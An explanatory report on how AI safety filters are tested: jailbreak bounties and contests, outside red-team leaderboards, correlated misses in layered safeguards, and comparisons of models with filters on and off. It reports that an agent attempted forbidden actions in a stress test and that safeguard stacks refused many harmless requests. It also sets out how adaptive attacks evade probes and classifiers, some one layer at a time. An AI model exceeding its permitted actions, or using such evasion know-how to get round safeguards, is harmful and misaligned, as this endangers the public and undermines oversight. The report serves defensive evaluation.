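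Later research has measured near copies directly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 and counted only long passages that closely matched the original book. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers extracted the text from Gemini and Grok without a jailbreak.

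Those recovery rates were unusually high. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. They used different settings for each system, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems fairly. They also tested the systems from outside, which makes it hard to tell whether a copying filter failed or none was running. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025.

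### Fixed material does not react

The attacks in a fixed test do not change in response to the filter. Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues collected were designed to get past a model's training, and their inventors had little reason to make them hard for a separate filter to detect. It is therefore not very surprising that filters caught so many. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the strongest attack would succeed against a defended one. Someone who can see what the filter blocks and adjust the attack may succeed much more often.

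Public test sets can also become too easy. Chao and colleagues published their jailbreak prompts partly so that developers could train against them. A filter trained on those prompts should do well when tested on them, even if it is no better at catching new ones.

Results can depend heavily on the test conditions. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under one adversarial condition.

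## Tests against people who adapt

An attacker can see what a filter blocks and try something else. Developers therefore test filters by inviting people to attack them, which is known as red-teaming. They often run these tests as bug bounties, paying participants for the flaws they report. Anthropic has published results from two large bounty programmes for its filters and one public contest. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute have run their own tests of several companies' systems.

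### The 2025 bounty and the public contest

Sharma and colleagues tested their first prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and motivated beginners. They counted 183 as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Participants received ten questions about CBRN weapons and had to find one way of asking that got answers to all ten. A report could earn up to $15,000.

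The researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, then graded the participants' answers against a list of the key facts it gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

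Success depended heavily on the question. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest one, while more than 30 did so for the easiest. Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was barely harmful, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

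They require answers to nearly all the questions because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the most successful participant. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model probably overstates the filter's protection because it treats the steps as independent.

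The published figure of more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming is conservative. The researchers' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though it relies partly on participants' own reports and may be too high. If all those hours were interchangeable, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of full breaks at about one per 1,600 hours. The bounty showed that a filter could withstand a lot of skilled effort, but the prototype that did so also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

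On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced the bounty results and opened a week-long public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

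One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with a limit of one per 1,600 hours, so the contest doesn't contradict the bounty. But it does show that failing to find a universal jailbreak can be weak evidence that none exists. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas during a real attack it could investigate suspicious users and patch the gaps they found. The earlier bounty, however, gave participants little reason to improve an attack once its answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, because they were paid at that point.

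### Four designs under attack

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four filter designs, with maximum prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and an answer again counted only if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability, or break, if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

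| Design | Breaks | Queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The paper gives the counts and rates, and the intervals follow from the counts. If breaks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

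P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

where λ is the expected number. For the exchange classifier, k is 2. The upper end of the interval is the λ at which testers would find two or fewer breaks only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025

This gives λ ≈ 7.22. The lower end is about 0.24, the λ at which they would find two or more breaks only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 226 gives a range of 0.001 to 0.032 breaks per thousand queries. The same calculation for 13 breaks gives λ between 6.9 and 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

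The exchange classifier's measured rate is less than half the older design's, but this only suggests a real difference, because its interval covers the older design's entire interval. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. The two designs had 15 breaks in total, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of those breaks about 25% of the time.

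Pooling the three newer designs, which all judge the answer together with the request, gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the older design, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, though this assumes the queries are independent.

The rules of the bounty also changed partway through. Before testing the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. These changes probably helped the attackers. But the company also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit, which may have led people to send more queries per idea and so lowered the number of breaks per query. The guarded model changed as well, from Claude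 Sonnet 3.7 behind the older design to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because most of the protection comes from the filter.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found a jailbreak that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions. The system also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, whereas the 2025 prototype refused 44%. That is a large practical advance, though the counts can't show that the production system is harder to break than the other designs in the table.

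The rate per query makes an attacker's job look harder than it was. There was one break in 198,000 queries, or 1,736 hours, but the person who found it reported spending 30 hours. The other 1,700 or so hours include the time of everyone who failed, many of whom may have been less skilled or less lucky.

The count of five breaks for the cascade also excludes the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty. The paper doesn't give the experts' hours or queries, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate. It credits FAR.AI and the British and American government AI institutes with attacking "various versions" of the system but doesn't give the results for each version.

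### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request or an answer can make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

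Errors in the model's answers give some protection against people without training, whom CBRN filters are mainly meant to stop. They can't easily tell a wrong instruction from a right one, and one error may ruin a long procedure. An expert could spot more of the errors but needs the model's help less. Attackers can also ask the same thing several times and compare the answers, though each query gives the filter another chance to block them.

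Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its usual name and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

By this measure, Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% of its accuracy under the two disguises. The accuracy of weapon instructions is hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy and others reduced it by up to 92%, even when they got past the refusals about equally often. Among the Llama models they tested, the larger ones did not lose less accuracy.

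A year later, jailbreaking reduced the accuracy of stronger models much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly using attacks that experienced red-teamers had developed against deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on five science tests, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. Opus 4.5, for example, could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

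Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mostly need recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. An attacker who needs help with long, multi-step work may therefore still get considerably worse help, but this loss in performance seems likely to keep shrinking as models improve. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the loss when they argue that a model is safe.

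The most worrying result in their paper comes from an automated attack that adapts by repeatedly querying the filter. They tried the finished attack on 25 harmful biology requests to each of three guarded models. Anthropic's latest deployed classifier missed 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Versions of the attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce the models' accuracy any further.

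That is very different from one break in 198,000 queries. The classifier may not have been the same version, and the figures also count different things. The bounty figure includes the failed queries leading up to a break, while the 92% to 100% figure covers only the attack's performance after its search had finished. The search presumably triggers many blocks, so a company that watches for accounts with unusual numbers of blocks would have its best chance of catching the attacker during the search, since there may be few blocks afterwards.

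### Prices, attempts and hours from outside testers

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies AI safety, reports how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. They tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They eliminated weak combinations in cheap early rounds, then tested the rest on all 72 requests in a domain. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of those requests. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

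| System, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that an attacker interested only in cyber requests could break Grok 4.5 for $24. The figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they are better suited to ranking the systems than to predicting the cost of a real attack. Expertise made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the combinations in the random set worked, compared with 77% in the expert's set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro,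 the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

None of these attacks adapted to the system under test. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live target because they cost too much to run across so many requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest systems, so a determined attacker might break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,000 with a different method. The test is most informative about the systems that failed it, since attackers didn't need to adapt to break them.

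The automatic judge also affected the count of universal jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed 33% of every biology jailbreak's successes, one that worked every time would have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten biology jailbreaks qualified on the older Grok 4.3. But the judge's misses make Timm and colleagues' finding that none qualified on Grok 4.5 less reassuring.

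The strong systems in this ranking had weaknesses a year earlier. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. FAR.AI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. Other developers have done much less. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

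Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public red-teaming contests, reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the figures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times Astra's for chemical misuse and about twice Astra's for biological misuse. The figures don't separate a model's own refusals from blocks by a filter. Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests from its contests, so many of these attacks may have come from people who were adapting to some other model. An attacker who concentrated on Astra could do better than 1.4%.

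Success was spread unevenly in the company's November 2026 contest. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%, but only 1,179 people (26%) had any, and they averaged 133 each. If every message had the same independent chance, someone who sent 200 would almost certainly have had at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Many of those who had none may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill, and people reusing a method once it worked, probably explain much of the unevenness.

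The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, jailbroke every system it tested, but the time it needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had concentrated their defences on the most serious risks.

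The institute also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attack. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

### Comparing the units

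Gray Swan counts every successful attempt as a break, while Cunningham and colleagues count only methods that work on at least six of eight questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% chance of a break per attempt is almost 2,800 times the rate for Anthropic's production filter, which is one break in 198,000 queries. Because the two rates count different things, this ratio doesn't show that Anthropic's system is thousands of times safer. The two measures suit different purposes, and each has its own distortions.

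| Unit | Example | What it is useful for | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 7 hours for a government expert | Judging who could afford to attack | The attacker's skill and tools, and whether failures count |
| Dollars | $58 for Grok 4.5 | Ranking systems under the same search | The choice of search method, and labour that the price leaves out |
| Breaks per query | 13 in 695,000 | Comparing filters under the same bounty rules | How many queries people send for each idea |
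| Breaks per attempt | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparing models on the same attacks | Which attacks the tester chose, and how little counts as a break |

Hours are usually the easiest measure to relate to a real attacker, but published times are often biased downwards. The mean of 33 hours for the five breaks of the cascade covers only people who succeeded, so a participant who gave up after 200 hours would not affect it. Automation also weakens the connection between hours and effort, since a program can search overnight unattended.

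All four units also leave out how much harm a break allows. Suppose one jailbreak takes ten minutes to find and yields a recipe that is already on public websites, while another takes 100 hours and gives reliable help with every stage of making a weapon. Measured only in hours, the ten-minute jailbreak looks like the worse failure.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with partners in its Glasswing project. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale scores four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what public tools already offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scores add up to a rating from "informational" at zero to "critical". In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for the industry. *New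 framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's scale to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and reports that it considers the capability gained, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy.

A severity rating helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed. Because the rating is a total, a narrow jailbreak that gives a large advantage may score the same as a broad one that gives a small advantage. The capability score also needs revising over time, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows.

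Developers can rate only the jailbreaks they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

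## Experiments on several filters in a row

Every filter misses something, so developers often use several in the hope that one may catch a dangerous answer that another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which need equipment that rarely fails but also have surveillance and emergency plans in case it does. A second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same answers as the first. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

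### When two filters miss the same thing

Suppose two filters judge the same exchanges, and they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the dangerous ones. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same exchanges. If each filter misses 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Independent filters would both miss only 1% of dangerous exchanges, but with ρ = 0.6 they would both miss 6.4%. The second filter still helps, because 10% would get through without it. However, it catches only 36% of what the first one misses, even though it catches 90% of dangerous exchanges overall.

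Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for gates on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a gate should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules overlapped much less with the judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions by themselves, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent layers.

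A filter's score when tested alone may be a poor measure of what it adds to a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, the layer on its own missed about a fifth fewer dangerous actions. But when the layer was combined with any three of the four judges, the extra rules didn't help the stack catch any more dangerous actions, because the judges already caught the ones those rules covered.

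Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges fail independently. On another team's set of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rules' misses overlapped considerably more with the judges' misses. The study also had nobody adapting to the gates, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran a similar study with attackers who adapt. They put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and used 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench. Most of their results are for Vicuna, because it refuses less often and the study needed failures to analyze.

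Two of the safeguards detect statistically unusual text. Two others are probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer, and a fifth is a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. The remaining two change how the model answers. A "refusal-priming" prompt encourages the model to decline, and a "perturbation aggregator" gives it several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of its responses.

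The main attack was an automated search that kept revising its prompts against whichever safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times for each safeguard and three times with none. They used the results to separate three questions:

- Can an attacker reach the same goals past each safeguard, using a new prompt for each?
- Do the safeguards miss the same prompts?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

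The joint-miss formula applies only to safeguards that receive the same prompt. An attacker might reach the same goal against each of two filters alone, but with a different prompt for each. If each filter blocks the prompt that gets past the other, the two filters together would stop both prompts.

The table gives results for single safeguards on Vicuna. The second attack used another language model to reword each request and tried far fewer prompts than the first. The last column covers 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

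| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

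### The same goals and the same prompts

Some goals are easier to reach than others, so two attacks will tend to succeed on the same ones regardless of the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect by comparing runs of the first attack with no safeguard. The correlation between two such runs averaged 0.62, so two safeguards that had no effect would show a correlation of about 0.62.

Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the no-safeguard baseline, and the three estimates of that baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair was distinguishable from it. By one estimate, the difficulty of the goals accounted for 71% of the average correlation. These results don't link the safeguards' shared failures to the way any two of them work, but they also don't show that the safeguards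 fail independently. Pairs that included the guard had correlations of 0.11 or less, but the guard let so few attacks through that there was little to correlate.

To find out whether safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 finished attack prompts and ran every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both gave the same results as the unguarded model, which is why their correlation was 1.00. The guard classifier blocked 786.

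On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but it made almost no difference to how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The middle-layer probe also shows that a probe can score well on ordinary prompts and still fail under attack. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on Vicuna, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 93% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful goals when they were stated plainly. It blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first attack produced by searching against it, because the search had pushed their scores into the range of harmless text.

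The guard classifier cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The second attack still succeeded 19% of the time, even though it tried a median of only 24 prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first. The guard flagged the first attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts, but the second attack found wordings that the guard classified as harmless.

The guard gave little protection against the second attack, which succeeded on 58 of 300 attempts (19%) with the guard and 67 (22%) with no safeguard. It cut successes by about 13%, compared with 96% under the first attack. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the first attack but was the best of the seven against the second.

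### Attacking the whole stack

With all seven safeguards, the first attack succeeded on 7 of 300 attempts on Vicuna. With only the guard classifier, it succeeded on 9. That difference is too small to show that the other six safeguards added anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a stack without the guard. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against that stack, compared with 65% against the perturbation aggregator, the best of the six on its own.

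The researchers had predicted 47% by counting the goals for which the attack got past all six safeguards when it faced each one separately. They attribute the gap mainly to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search could explain much of it. A goal counts toward the prediction only if six separate searches all succeed, while an attack on the real stack needs only one successful search.

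The joint-miss formula gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. With no safeguard, each search succeeds on 74% of goals, and the correlation between searches is 0.62. Two searches would therefore both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67% of goals. The same method would predict a 67% success rate for two safeguards that do nothing, when the true rate is 74%. The results for the two probes are very similar, with a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 75%.

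Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were each refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, so the predicted refusal rate for the stack was 0.60. The stack refused all 60 of those requests and 23 more that no single safeguard had refused, for a measured rate of 0.83. Luck in the search can't explain the extra refusals, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts that the stack would refuse. Two of the layers change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

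On another set of 400 harmless but borderline requests, the full stack refused 398. It would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests, but it was still a poor choice, because the guard alone stopped nearly as many attacks and refused 26 of the first 100 harmless requests.

Filters that wrongly block the same requests annoy fewer users than filters that wrongly block different ones. If the seven safeguards had refused independently, the predicted rate of wrongful refusals would have been 0.81 instead of 0.60. Adding a very different kind of filter may catch more attacks, but it is also likely to block more harmless requests.

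### Multiplying published rates

Multiplying the miss rates of two filters gives the share of dangerous exchanges that get past both only if the filters' misses are independent and both catch rates hold for the same attack. Under those conditions, filters with published catch rates of 90% and 95% would together miss 0.5%. A guard that cuts successes by 96% under one attack and 13% under another has no single catch rate to use in this calculation.

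Multiplying attack success rates adds another mistake. For the six safeguards other than the guard, the product is about 14%, far below the measured 57%. The 26% of attempts that failed with no safeguard already lower each rate, so multiplying the six rates counts those failures six times.

An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, who broke a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage. Suppose each of two independent filters lets through one random attempt in 100. An attacker relying on luck to get past both needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt, and can find a way past the second that still gets past the first, about 200 may be enough.

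A second filter still reduces the leak if it catches anything the first one misses and doesn't weaken the rest of the system. Even the six weak safeguards did somewhat better together than the best of them alone. But measuring the size of the gain requires testing the whole stack.

### Probes and classifiers on larger models

The experiment provides less evidence about the filters that large developers use. Vicuna and Llama-2 are old and small, the attacks ran on an academic budget, and six of the seven safeguards did little against the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards sometimes fail. On Llama-2, the full stack let through none of 300 attempts, so there were no failures to correlate. Using 0.62 as the value of ρ for two modern filters would be a mistake.

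Cunningham and colleagues found more encouraging results with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two text classifiers of different sizes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, combining the two classifiers gave a modest improvement over using one, and combining the probe with the larger classifier gave a much bigger improvement. Although all three had learned from the same kind of data, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, probably because the probe reads activations instead of text.

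Cunningham and colleagues chose each filter's weight using the same exchanges they used to test the combination, which tends to make the result look better than it should. However, equal weights did nearly as well. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were recordings, so nobody was trying to fool both filters at once. The production system uses this pairing, but its bounty results don't show how much the pairing contributed.

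Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that adding a text classifier to a probe improved the results even when the classifier was the weaker of the two.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a text classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. On prompts made with published jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When another model had worked the harmful request into a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers then let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either filter alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers also warn that their techniques do not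 significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The largest of these tests, on a model with 501 billion parameters, also found that probes and text classifiers had different strengths. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on long records of agents at work. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a practice set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

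Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had already got past the model's existing safeguards. Adding the probe cut the overall success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is much better than any probe did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, possibly in part because the model was larger and the training set far larger. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's search had adapted to theirs. The 0.56% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know the probe exists. Even in these recordings, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

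## Comparisons with the filter on and off

The most direct way to separate a filter's effect from the model's own refusals is to send the same requests twice, once with the filter and once without. Sharma and colleagues did this with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% of the prompts succeeded without the filter, compared with 4.4% with it.

### Two readings of one result

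The prompts produced about 8,600 harmful answers without the filter and about 440 with it, a reduction of roughly 95%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with ordinary users, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filter on, or about 19 more refusals, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The same result is poor for the model, because Claude itself refused only 14% of the prompts and adding a filter did not change that. Readers could not have inferred this weakness from the 4.4% figure alone, since a cautious model behind a much weaker filter could leak just as little. If Anthropic's filter failed, the leak rate would rise about 20-fold.

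The 86% comes from a set of prompts that included many of the most effective attacks then known, so it doesn't mean that Claude answered most harmful requests. Claude would presumably have refused far more of the same requests if they had been written in plain language. The prompts were also fixed, so neither figure predicts how well the system would do against people who adapt their attacks.

In a later summary, Anthropic said the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the model's training. This figure leaves out the model's own refusals, which are included in the better-known "over 95%" for the whole guarded system. The two figures are close only because the model refused so few attacks itself.

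*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same split in AI agents by counting both what they attempted and what took effect. In one stress condition, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions 82% of the time but completed them only 41% of the time, because outside controls stopped the rest. An evaluator who counted only completed violations would have missed half of the attempts. Attempts could be counted without switching the controls off, because such controls can log every action they stop. A filter that reads the model's answers can likewise log the ones it blocks. But if a filter blocks a request before the model receives it, no log can show how the model would have responded.

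Chance can also distort a comparison, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. To control for this, *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent system, runs each type of attacker against the unprotected and protected versions with the same random seed. According to the paper, this eliminates confounding factors. Using the same seed makes the comparison fairer, but only for attackers who don't adapt.

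### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models allow a similar comparison because they share the same weights but have different filters. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the two models score about the same when Fable's classifiers don't trigger. When the classifiers do trigger, Fable scores about as well as its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

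Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%), compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. With the safeguards on, the classifiers triggered consistently across all the cyber capability tests. Anthropic therefore gives no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1 and describes its performance on cyber tasks as "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8.

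From this, the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. That is true only for people who fail to get past the classifiers, and the requests in capability tests are undisguised. The card covers jailbreaks separately and describes them as extremely difficult but not impossible. Anyone who managed one could get help from a model performing much closer to the 98% result than to Opus 4.8's level.

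Comparing the two versions also shows how the filter hurts legitimate users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of cyber safeguards on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Handing requests to an older model can therefore expose users to weaknesses that the newer one may not have.

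A developer can also repair a weakness in the filter without changing the model. US export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June after researchers found a way around its cyber safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The weights were unchanged, according to paddo, so the technique presumably still worked on the model without the filter.

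"Off" can mean several things, and results are comparable only if it means the same thing in each test. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. There is also a helpful-only version, which was not trained to refuse.

| Version | Training to refuse | Filters | What a test of it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded system | Yes | Yes | What the public can get |
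| Relaxed filters | Yes | Some | What approved customers can get |
| Filters off | Yes | No | How well the training holds up alone |
| Helpful-only | No | No | What the model could do with every safeguard gone |

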